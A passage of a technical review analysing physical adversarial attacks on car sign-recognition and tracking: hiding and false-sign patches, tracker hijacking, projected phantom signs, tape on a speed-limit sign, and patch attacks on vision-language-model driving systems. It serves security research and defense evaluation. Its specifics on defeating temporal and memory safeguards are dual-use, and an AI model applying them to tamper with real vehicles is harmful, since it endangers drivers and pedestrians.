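Most of RP2's 71.2% success rate comes from YOLOv2's short detection range, since every miss beyond 20 m counts as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

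The attacks also worked mostly when the car was still too far from the sign for a missed detection to matter. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop, so it must be tracking the sign before it gets that close. SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in every frame beyond 25 m, but in fewer than 10% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Wang and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the car was always tracking the sign while it could still brake in time.

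Thirty runs per attack are enough to rule out frequent violations, but not rare ones. If the true rate were the same at all three speeds, it could still be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. The baseline results are also inconsistent. The first set lists no violations for an unaltered sign at any speed, but a later comparison, limited to cases in which the unaltered sign caused no violations, excludes YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The later version is more plausible for YOLOv2 at 35 mph, because the car needs about 20 m to stop and the detector can't detect the sign from any farther away.

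### Fitting the pattern to the last braking point

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which keeps the existing attack methods but changes the sign sizes for which they optimise the pattern. Earlier attacks used expectation over transformation with sizes drawn uniformly from a range, as if a sign appeared equally often at every size in the camera's images.

The real distribution follows from the pinhole relation. Let L be the sign's real width, f the focal length and s the sign's width in pixels, so that the distance to the sign is Lf/s. A car that starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v, with η frames per second, has covered vF/η after F frames. The two distances add up to D₀:

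D₀ = Lf/s + vF/η

Solving for F gives the number of frames recorded by the time the sign has grown to size s:

F = (D₀ − Lf/s) × η/v

The derivative of F is the number of frames the car records for each additional pixel of width:

dF/ds = ηLf / (vs²)

SysAdv therefore samples each size s with probability proportional to 1/s². If the possible sizes were 50, 100 and 200 pixels, it would choose them 76%, 19% and 5% of the time, while uniform sampling would choose each a third of the time. Wang's team checked the formula by recording the sign's size during 30 simulated drives, and the distribution had the predicted shape.

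SysAdv also restricts the sizes to those corresponding to distances where detection affects whether the car stops. The near limit is the minimum braking distance, since a detection any closer is too late for the car to stop in time. The far limit is the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign in a small share of frames.

This restriction matters because a pattern that has to work at every size tends to work less well at each one. In a purely simulated test, the team optimised one RP2 pattern for widths of 30 to 100 pixels and another for 30 to 416 pixels. The narrow-range pattern hid the sign in 68% of frames between 10 and 15 m and 81% between 15 and 20 m, while the wide-range pattern hid it in 0% and 1%. Within 5 m of the sign, where the car can no longer stop in time, the wide-range pattern hid it in 99% of frames and the narrow-range pattern in 7%.

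The team printed the new patterns, filmed them the same way and repeated the simulated drives. The table gives the share of runs with a violation.

| Attack and speed | Original | 1/s² sampling only | Restricted range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
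| FTE on YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10%, after a further change |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The first row shows that the average per-frame success rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. The new sampling raised RP2's average only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations went from none to nine in ten. The gain came almost entirely between 10 and 20 m, where the original pattern had been weak.

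FTE failed most clearly against YOLOv5 at 25 mph. A slower car is harder to fool because it sees the sign from closer up before it has to decide whether to stop. At 25 mph, it can wait until it is about 10 m away. The new pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 m, so the car always stopped. The team then smoothed the pattern by adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The smoothed pattern hid the sign in 42.1% of frames at that distance, but its success rate between 20 and 25 m fell from 93.4% to 23.8%. The car could then track the sign from farther away, and only one run in ten ended in a violation.

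Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker settings and the braking rate for FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. They tested braking at 3.4 m/s², which they call safe deceleration, and at 6.0 m/s², the maximum.

| H and R | Original, 3.4 m/s² | SysAdv, 3.4 m/s² | Original, 6.0 m/s² | SysAdv, 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 and 5 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 and 40 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

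SysAdv averaged about 98% and the original attack 18%. Raising R from 6 to 40 gave no protection, probably because the SysAdv pattern hides the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 35 and 20 m, so the car almost never creates a track that a high R could preserve.

The results for gentle braking are less reliable. At a constant 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 36 m to stop from 35 mph, and the original attack hides the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 m. The attack should therefore have caused a violation in almost every run, but it did so in only 20% to 50% of them, so the simulated car probably braked harder than the setting suggests. The comparison also doesn't include an unaltered sign. YOLOv5 detects an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, so some of these violations may have had little to do with the attack.

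All these patterns are white-box attacks. Later work has adopted SysAdv as a test case. For example, *AdROD* (2026) used one SysAdv pattern to evaluate a defense in a closed loop. The method also works for other objects, raising the average collision rate of a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from 47% to 82%. Since the original T-shirt attack already caused many collisions, the older attacks' complete failure on stop signs in the tested settings does not generalize to all hiding attacks.

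### What random dropping assumes

The program drops detections at random within each distance band, so misses in successive frames are independent, an assumption that largely determines the results. If the car needs four detections in a row at 20 frames per second before the last braking point (about 10, 15 or 20 m, depending on its speed), the published detection rates are enough to estimate the violation rate without a simulator.

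| SysAdv pattern and speed | Estimated violations | Simulated violations |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, 25 mph | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 25 mph | 56% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 30 mph | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 25 mph, smoothed | 3% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 30 mph | 81% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 35 mph | 100% | 100% |

With only ten runs per cell, chance could easily explain these differences. The estimate is too pessimistic for the original RP2 at 25 mph, where it gives 29% and the simulation recorded no violations. Still, the planner and brakes seem to do little beyond setting the distance at which the car must have a track. The outcome depends mostly on the detection rates just before that distance and on how the missed detections are distributed across frames.

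Clustered misses could make an attack more or less dangerous than the simulation suggests. SIB hides the sign from YOLOv3 in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If misses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is less than one in a million, so a tracker with R = 6 practically never loses the sign there. But if the same 9.6% came from approaches in which glare or the angle of the light hid the sign throughout that range, the car would lose it in about one approach in ten.

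For a stronger pattern, the car can commit fewer violations when missed detections are clustered in some approaches than when they are scattered across all of them. SysAdv hides the sign from YOLOv3 in 34.7% of frames between 10 and 15 m. Scattered misses at that rate often interrupt a run of four detections, so the estimated violation rate at 25 mph is as high as 56%. If the sign were instead hidden throughout that range on 34.7% of approaches and visible throughout it on the others, the violation rate would be about 35%.

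The team's videos might have shown how misses cluster within a band, but the simulation used only the average for each band. Replaying the videos in order would not have reproduced a drive either, because the team filmed each band separately. At 30 frames per second, the 400 frames for each 5 m band last 13 seconds, in which our example car would travel about 150 m. The camera must therefore have moved far more slowly than a car, or the team combined several recordings.

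### False signs also need range

Appearing attacks depend on distance too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as traffic signs but most people don't. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs, but never for any of three older patterns in ten runs each.

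Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In a separate physical comparison using YOLOv3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 m, while SIB's false stop sign worked only from about 15 m. SIB had fooled the same detector in 98.6% of digital test images, so its per-frame success rate was again a poor predictor of the car's behavior.

Range may not be the whole explanation. Our example car records about 27 frames over 15 m, far more than the three or four a tracker needs, so a steadily detected false sign should still have created a track. The car's planner might ignore a stop sign that appears so late. The simulated car may also have used a detector other than YOLOv3, and SIB transfers badly, succeeding in less than 7% of images on most of the other detectors in the digital test.

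*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) varied how long a false sign stayed in view. The team printed a flower picture containing a hidden stop sign pattern on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. The car stopped for the same picture on a sign post much as it would for a real sign, but it did not stop for a single pedestrian in any of ten runs because the shirt was too small. The team then split the picture between two pedestrians, positioned so that the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it stopped in up to 50% of runs when they walked at roughly the car's speed.

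The team concludes that the false signal must persist over time to affect the car. This fits a driving system that requires agreement between frames, but does not prove that the car uses one. Walking alongside the car also gives the pattern many more chances to succeed, so even a system that reacted to a single frame would stop more often.

### Diverting a track instead of erasing it

An attacker can also target the tracker itself. To erase a track, a hiding attack must succeed in R consecutive frames, and R is 60 in the strictest setting that Jia and colleagues considered. They found that an attacker could instead divert the track in two to three frames on average, a method they call tracker hijacking.

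The pattern removes the detector's real box around the object and creates a false box of similar shape, shifted slightly to one side. The tracker accepts the false box because it still overlaps the predicted one. The Kalman filter then treats the shift as movement and predicts that the object will keep moving in that direction.

Suppose a box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker accepts any overlap of at least 0.3. A false box shifted by 50 pixels has an overlap of 0.33, so it passes. If the filter's gain K is 0.75, the filter moves its estimate by 37.5 pixels. If it also infers a speed of 20 pixels per frame, it predicts a shift of 57.5 pixels for the next frame. The real box, now visible again, overlaps that prediction by only 0.27, so the tracker rejects it, and the object is separated from its track after a single false frame.

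After a diversion, the tracker keeps the diverted track for R frames without a matching detection, while the real object needs H new detections before it has a track again. At 30 frames per second, with R = 60 and H = 6, the tracker keeps a false object for two seconds and has no track for the real one for 0.2 seconds. A high R protects against erasure but prolongs the effect of a diversion.

When the attack worked in three consecutive frames, it diverted nearly every track, while an attack that only removed the box succeeded at most about 25% of the time. When the diverting attack worked in a single frame, its success rate was 50% or 30%, depending on how much weight the filter gave the detector's output.

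These results come from 20 video clips that the team selected from 100 random ones, and all the targets were vehicles. The patches were digital, and the program computed a new one for each attacked frame, whereas a printed pattern cannot change between frames.

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had trouble reproducing the attack's strength. Against Apollo's tracker, it succeeded only 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. It often removed the real box without creating a false one, or left the real box in place. Their own version first makes the detector replace the real box with a false one, then adjusts the false box's position and shape. It diverted 98.1% of tracks in digital tests and needed 2.8 frames on average.

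Ma and colleagues also printed patches 74 cm across, mounted them on the back of a real car and filmed it. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of the 40 videos. When they fed the diverted positions into a simulated Apollo car, 81.3% of runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. Tracker hijacking works outside digital images, but this attack also targeted vehicles, not traffic signs.

A stop sign would be a less rewarding target in one respect, since the car can track it again after H detections. However, label votes belong to a track, so if an attacker broke the track of a sign that the car had already read correctly many times, the new track would start without those votes. If the attacker's pattern also caused misreadings at close range, they would then compete only with votes from the most recent frames. Neither team tested this, and a system that stores confirmed signs separately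 from its tracks would keep them if a track broke.

### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with a vision-language model, which takes camera images and describes the scene and the next action in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. It concludes that attacks on these models can last long enough to succeed even when several frames must agree.

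Their two scenes used patches on a bus shelter and a motorway billboard, and neither involved a traffic sign. The bus shelter patch was meant to make the model overlook a pedestrian on a crossing and recommend accelerating. The billboard patch was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The model made the intended recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the patches, and made the same unsafe recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without them.

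The longest unbroken series of unsafe recommendations in each run averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. From this, Fernandez and colleagues infer that a defense requiring three to five frames to agree would fail, but they did not test a vote or any other temporal defense.

The frame rate affects this inference. The team took one frame every half second, so six to eight frames last three to four seconds, and five agreeing frames span two seconds. A 20-frame-per-second camera would record nine more frames between each pair, and the study gives no results for those. An error present at every half-second check for three seconds probably also appears in most of the frames between checks, so a vote over a quarter of a second would be unlikely to stop it. The inference is plausible for these models but untested.

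The errors seem to be somewhat clustered. If a patch had an independent 75% chance of succeeding in each of ten frames, its longest run of consecutive successes would average about five frames, fewer than the reported six to eight. The longest runs are hard to reconcile with the motorway scene, though. The billboard is visible over 80 m, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds at a constant 85 km/h. That is enough time for only seven frames, but the reported average for LeapVAD is 7.8.

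In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested patches on models other than those the patches were computed for. They used the same models, scenes and sampling rate, with five runs per scene. In the crossing scene, the patches still succeeded in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. Combining the predictions of several models left success rates of 58% to 64%, so agreement between models also gave only limited protection. The researchers argue that such persistent errors could overwhelm temporal filtering, but they did not test a filter either.

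Both studies evaluated the recommendations in individual frames and reported no collision rates. They are relevant to traffic signs mainly because they show that a patch can influence a model's output for several seconds without covering the relevant object. A tracker following the pedestrian or the sign would detect nothing unusual about that object's position.

### Choosing between measured and rendered images

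Simulation lets researchers repeat a drive with one setting changed and observe crashes they could not risk on a road. The SysAdv tests could therefore compare R = 6 with R = 40 for the same pattern, which is impossible in a production car with fixed software. How far the results apply to real roads depends on how the simulated car gets its detections.

Wang's team measured detection rates with real prints, daylight and a real camera, but did not preserve the order of the misses. Simulators that render the pattern inside the scene, as in the DiffSign and pedestrian tests, produce a continuous sequence of views, but with artificial light and only the blur and colour errors that the software models. A combined test would replay continuous recordings from a moving car through the tracker. It would still need a way to adjust the images once the simulated car brakes and no longer follows the recorded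 drive.

Neither approach can provide the settings of a production car. Wang and colleagues list the effect on real vehicles and commercial systems as an open question. Their simulated car had no spatial memory, so it could lose a sign after R missed frames. Memory would help against a pattern that hides the sign only after the car has confirmed it, but not against SysAdv on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, where the car almost never confirms the sign in time.

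## Tests on production cars

Carmakers keep their software secret, so researchers can test a production car only by driving it past an altered sign and watching the dashboard. Before 2025, two academic teams had done this with printed patterns meant to hide a sign or make a false one appear. Each team tested one car model and tried each pattern once. Wang and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the 2023 simulation, then tested four car models with repeated runs.

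### Three hiding attacks on four cars

To protect the manufacturers, the team reveals only that its four cars are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs and one reads both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. On each pair, the team tried RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks from the simulated drives. It computed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations, all of them transfer attacks.

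The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, in similar sunlight, starting about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the stop sign before passing it or, for speed limit signs, the new limit as it passed. The cars displayed every unaltered sign.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes were on the stop sign, in the car that reads both types of sign. The successful attacks were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. When the team swapped the two models, neither attack worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

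| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Transfer rate of the rebuilt attack on six open detectors | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 2 of 30 |

Part of this gap is unrelated to production cars. Wang's team again had to rebuild the attacks, and its version of FTE transferred much less well even to other open detectors, so the fairer starting point is about 39%. The 39% is a share of frames, while the 6.67% is a share of drives, so the two would differ even if the cars used the same detectors.

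With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. The 28 failed combinations together make up 84 runs without a success, so their average success rate is below about 3.5% at the same confidence level. The team stopped at three runs because testing 14 signs already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

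The low speed made the sign harder to hide because the car had more frames in which to detect it. At 5 mph, the car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, and a camera with 20 frames per second would record almost 450 frames, about six times as many as our example car gets on its whole approach. The same patterns might hide the sign better at 25 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four, so the true share is probably smaller.

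### A sign that stays stored for a minute

The team suspected that spatial memory was one reason for the low success rate, and tested for it with unaltered signs. The car stood still while the researchers held up a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had been. A stored speed limit would appear on the display as the car passed that place, while a stored stop sign would stay on the display until that point.

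The car that recognizes only stop signs lost the sign in every trial. The other three cars retained it in every trial, even after a minute, which is far longer than an ordinary tracker would retain it. A tracker that paused while the car was stationary could produce the same result, but only if the car finished the remaining drive before the track expired.

Cars need such a memory because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. All three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only once they were halfway past the sign, so they had to store the reading after the sign had left the camera's view.

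### Winning every segment or just one

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into two formulas. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect an unaltered sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car travels vt in that time, so the approach consists of m = d/(vt) segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign.

To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed in every segment, because one failure puts the sign into memory. If the segments are independent, the chances multiply:

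hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Here f₁ is the attack's success rate in the first segment, f₂ the rate in the second, and so on. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its chance of success is one minus the product of the failure rates:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack succeeds independently in each of five segments 50% of the time, hiding a sign, which requires success in all five, works on 3.1% of approaches. Making a sign appear requires success in only one segment and works on 96.9%. Because any attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one, appearing is never harder than hiding when their per-segment success rates are equal.

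Researchers usually measure success in distance bands that don't match these segments. If there are n bands of equal length, each band contains m/n segments. The formulas then raise each band's rate to that power:

hiding success = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d/(nvt))

appearing success = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d/(nvt))

The team applied them to new recordings of the older attacks. The white-box results for RP2 were as follows.

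| Distance to the sign | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which RP2 hid the sign | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The attack's result depends heavily on how far the car drives while it stores the sign. The six rates average 56.8%, which looks moderately strong. But if the car stores a sign within 5 m of driving, each band is one segment, and the product of the six rates is only 0.65%.

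| Speed and storage time | Distance driven while storing | Hiding success for RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph, 1 second | 2.2 m | 0.001% |
| 25 mph, 0.45 seconds | 5 m | 0.65% |
| 25 mph, 1 second | 11.2 m | 10.5% |
| 35 mph, 1 second | 15.6 m | 20% |

Wang's team averaged the result over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and reported 6.6%. Applying the formula directly gives about 5%. The figures probably differ because the team averages the rates of neighbouring bands when a segment spans several. By the same measure, SIB falls from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% of approaches, and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

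Including memory, by contrast, raises the success rate of appearing attacks. Measured by frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded on 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack on 45.1%. Refining an appearing attack therefore adds little to its success with memory. Adding SIB's nested near-and-far design to an RP2 appearing pattern raised its per-frame success rate by 22%, but raised its success rate with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

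### What the formulas assume

Multiplying the rates assumes that segments are independent, which is as doubtful as assuming that frames are. Suppose an attack's success depends only on the weather, and it works in all five segments on half the days and in none on the others. Each segment has a 50% success rate, but hiding succeeds on 50% of approaches instead of 3.1%, and appearing on 50% instead of 96.9%. If segments tend to succeed or fail together, the formulas underestimate the success rate for hiding and overestimate it for appearing.

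The formulas also treat the share of frames in which an attack succeeds as its chance of succeeding over the whole segment, although the two can differ considerably. Suppose a segment has 20 frames, the car stores a sign after three detections in a row, and misses are independent. A pattern that hides the sign in 50% of frames would keep the car from storing it in only 21% of segments, while one that hides it in 90% of frames would do so in 98%. Strong hiding attacks may therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, and weak ones less often.

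A third difficulty is that the published measure of success for stop signs is a good guide to what the driver will see on the display, but not to whether the car can still stop. The attack fails under this measure if the sign appears on the display at any time before the car passes it. RP2 fails mostly between 5 and 10 m from the sign, but a car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop. If only the bands beyond 10 m count, RP2's success rises from 0.65% to 16% for a car that stores a sign within 5 m, and from 10.5% to 43% for one that needs a second.

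### Why memory cannot explain the test results

These results suggest that memory was not the main protection. The car without it displayed the stop sign despite all six patterns, and the only car that any pattern fooled had a memory.

| Car and sign | Spatial memory | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
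| Car 3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

The simplest explanation for car 1 is that its detector detected the altered signs often enough for an ordinary tracker. The same may be true of cars 3 and 4. Their memory would then have made no difference, because a car that detects the sign in most frames displays it with or without memory. Only one car in the test lacked a memory, so this evidence is weak, but it does not support the idea that memory stopped the attacks. Wang and colleagues call memory only one possible major factor.

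Car 2's results are harder to explain. Its approach lasted up to 22 seconds, and detecting the sign for one second was enough for it to store a reading. If a pattern had hidden the sign in each one-second segment with 95% probability, independently, it would have had less than a 4% chance of hiding the sign in all three runs. Both successful patterns must therefore have worked almost continuously. Yet with RP2's average transfer rates on the open detectors, the formula gives the attack less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success at this speed and a one-second storage time.

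The averages are misleading because they mix detectors that a pattern fools with detectors that it doesn't. On the cars, every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. This is consistent with the outcome depending mainly on whether a pattern suits a particular network. If so, using more frames or adding a memory would help little against a pattern that does.

A low average success rate is also less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker targeting a particular model can buy or rent one and try patterns until one works. Of the six stop sign patterns tried on car 2, two worked.

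### Pictures that cars display as signs

Wang's team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The best evidence on appearing attacks comes from Ma and colleagues, whose DiffSign pictures had stopped the simulated car. They computed the pictures using YOLOv5, printed them as posters 60 cm across and drove two production cars past them. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another, made for the second car, imitated a "Children Crossing" sign.

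The posters stood directly in front of the car or off to the side. The team drove past ten times in each scenario while a passenger in the back watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored in one run could not count as a success in the next. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

This contrast with the 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the two formulas, but the tests differ in too many ways to prove them. They used different attacks and possibly different cars, and Ma's team did not try the older appearing patterns on its vehicles. DiffSign also succeeds in most frames without memory. Its 5 km/h picture fooled the open detector in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day and 96.6% at night, so a majority vote over frames would also have accepted it.

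The stop sign picture would be a better test. Its per-frame success rate was 85.4% in sunlight but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues expect that spatial memory would make the attack certain to succeed on a production car, even at night. That is plausible because the picture works much better at some distances than it does on average, but they did not drive a production car past it at night.

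Most people would not mistake a DiffSign picture for a real sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign and 68% for another method, which left the word "STOP" in its pictures. However, only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### Signs that last a fraction of a second

A false sign can be an ordinary picture of a sign rather than a disguised pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used projectors and digital billboards to show such pictures to a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a camera system that owners can add to their cars. Any good detector should recognise the pictures because they look like real signs, so the main question for a temporal defense is how long they have to stay visible.

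In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted the Mobileye 630 PRO to a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h towards a screen. When they projected a speed limit sign for 100 milliseconds, in which time the car moved only 0.7 m, the device displayed the sign. Shorter projections failed, which the team attributes to the camera's frame rate.

Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla. The 2020 team reports that a stop sign shown for only 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement also made the car stop in the middle of the road. In a separate demonstration, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) hid a stop sign for half a second in an advertisement on a 42-inch television, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped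 for it.

The makers do not publish how many frames their systems require, but a camera with 20 frames per second gives a rough idea.

| System and result | Duration of the image | Frames at 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO, shortest successful projection | 0.10 s | 2 |
| Tesla Model X, stop for a billboard image | 0.125 s | 2 or 3 |
| Tesla Model X, reliable recognition | 0.42 s | 8 or 9 |
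| Tesla Model X, television demonstration | 0.50 s | 10 |

The open driving systems described earlier need three or four detections before they create a track. At this frame rate, the Mobileye device would need even fewer, though a faster camera could have recorded more frames in the same time. A rule requiring one second of agreement would have rejected all four images. An attacker could still project the sign for longer, but people nearby would be more likely to notice.

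The Mobileye device rejected some false signs. It ignored speed limits projected in seven wrong shapes, such as triangles and stars, and any sign less than 16 cm across, but neither the shape check nor the size check depends on time. It also accepted wrong colours, and it displayed a projected "88" as a limit of 80 and a "71" as 70. In a more realistic test, the team projected a sign from a drone in a city, and the device displayed a limit of 90 km/h where the real one was 30.

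Spatial memory makes a brief sign more useful to an attacker. In the memory test, three cars kept a genuine sign in memory for a minute after detecting it for one second. Anyone could probably produce the same effect by holding up a real speed limit sign for a second, without a computer or projector.

Both companies disputed that the first phantom experiments had found a flaw. According to *Phantom Menace*, Mobileye replied that its system had seen an image of a street sign, "and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment on how the car behaved after its internal settings were changed, because the researchers had switched on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs. After the billboard tests, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over.

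Mobileye's answer reasonably describes what the detector does, but the driver is still shown a false speed limit. The researchers' own remedy uses four small networks to check an object's light, context, surface and depth, rather than requiring agreement over a longer period. In their tests, it recognised 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real objects. Such a check could also reject a projection that lasts all night, which a vote over frames cannot do.

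### A strip of tape on a speed limit

Wang and colleagues did not test misclassification attacks, and neither formula covers them. If a car keeps its first stored reading, the outcome depends on the segment farthest from the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the outcome for a speed limit depends on the nearest segment. For a stop sign, the driver might see the correct and incorrect signs in turn, or both at once.

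The same attack can therefore succeed on one car and fail on another. An infrared display that works only from a distance would defeat a car that keeps the first reading, but not one that updates its memory. A fine pattern that works only at close range would defeat the second car but not the first.

McAfee, a security company, found a very simple alteration that avoids the problem because it works at every distance. Its researchers used their own sign classifier to compute stickers and put four of them on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera read the sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one by one and found that a single strip of black tape about 5 cm long was enough to cause the misreading. The tape extended the middle bar of the 3, making it look more like an 8.

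The tape is coarser than most computed patterns. With the camera from our example, it would cover about 3 pixels at 45 m, 7 at 20 m and 13 at 10 m. The misreading was easy to reproduce, so the camera probably made the same mistake in most frames where it could read the number. A label vote would then have returned 85.

The false reading also affected the car's speed, but only after the driver double-tapped a lever to set the cruise control to the detected limit. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that the cars had sped up by 50 mph. But in McAfee's account, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

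McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras, but Mobileye said its newer versions handled such cases. A 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera read the altered sign correctly, though McAfee describes this test as very limited. Only Mobileye can tell whether the improvement came from better training, a different camera or a stricter rule for combining frames.

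### What a test from outside the car cannot show

A production car may display the correct sign despite an attack because the detector read the sign in every frame, a vote corrected a few errors, or the memory preserved one early reading. Wang and colleagues could rule out stored maps, because no map contained the temporary signs on their rooftop. They could not separate the other causes or explain why two patterns worked only against one car's stop-sign recognition.

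The projection times have the same limitation. Reliable recognition after 0.42 seconds might mean that the Tesla requires about eight agreeing frames, or that it accepts a sign after a single detection. A single-detection system that detects the sign in 30% of frames independently would recognise it within eight frames 94% of the time. The successful 0.125-second image fits single detection, or a rule that needs only two or three frames, better than an eight-frame rule.

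The display may not show everything the car has detected, either. Three of the four cars in Wang's test display a speed limit only after passing the sign, so the display alone doesn't show when they first read it. Other functions may use a reading that the driver never sees, or ignore one that appears on the dashboard. Software updates after a test can change any of this behaviour.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps without the manufacturers' help. The memory test used only unaltered signs, but researchers could repeat it with an altered one, showing it for one second from 30 m, then from 25 m, and so on, clearing the memory each time. If the car later displays the sign, it can read the altered sign from that distance. This would give success rates for each segment of a production car's approach, and a full drive past the same sign would then test whether multiplying those rates predicts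 the result.

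## The time and distance that waiting for agreement costs

A car that waits for ten frames to agree can reject a false sign that appears for a tenth of a second, but it also starts braking later for a real one. Whether it has time to wait depends on its speed, its brakes and the distance at which it first detects the sign.

Collecting ten frames at 20 per second takes half a second, in which a car at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) moves 7.8 m. Calculating the vote adds almost nothing to this delay; the vote that Kaur and colleagues tested took about 10 microseconds. A faster computer would shorten the wait for frames only if the current one were too slow to process every frame.

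Waiting for frames to agree should delay only the car's response to the sign, so that the car can keep steering by current images. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) delayed every command to a simulated car, including steering. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 11 of 12 runs. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most one and collided in at least ten. The car also updated its commands less often at the longer delays, which probably made the results worse. Four frames at 20 per second also take 200 milliseconds, so a car that delayed its steering for a four-frame vote might do just as badly.

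### How many frames fit before the last braking point

For a stop sign, the car has to decide before the last point from which it can still stop. Weng and Yun give the usual formula for the stopping distance at speed v and deceleration a, with a delay L between the camera and the brakes:

stopping distance = v²/(2a) + vL

The first term is the braking distance. Leaving out L for now, the number of frames the car can record before it has to brake is its frame budget:

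frame budget = frames per second × (detection range − braking distance) / speed

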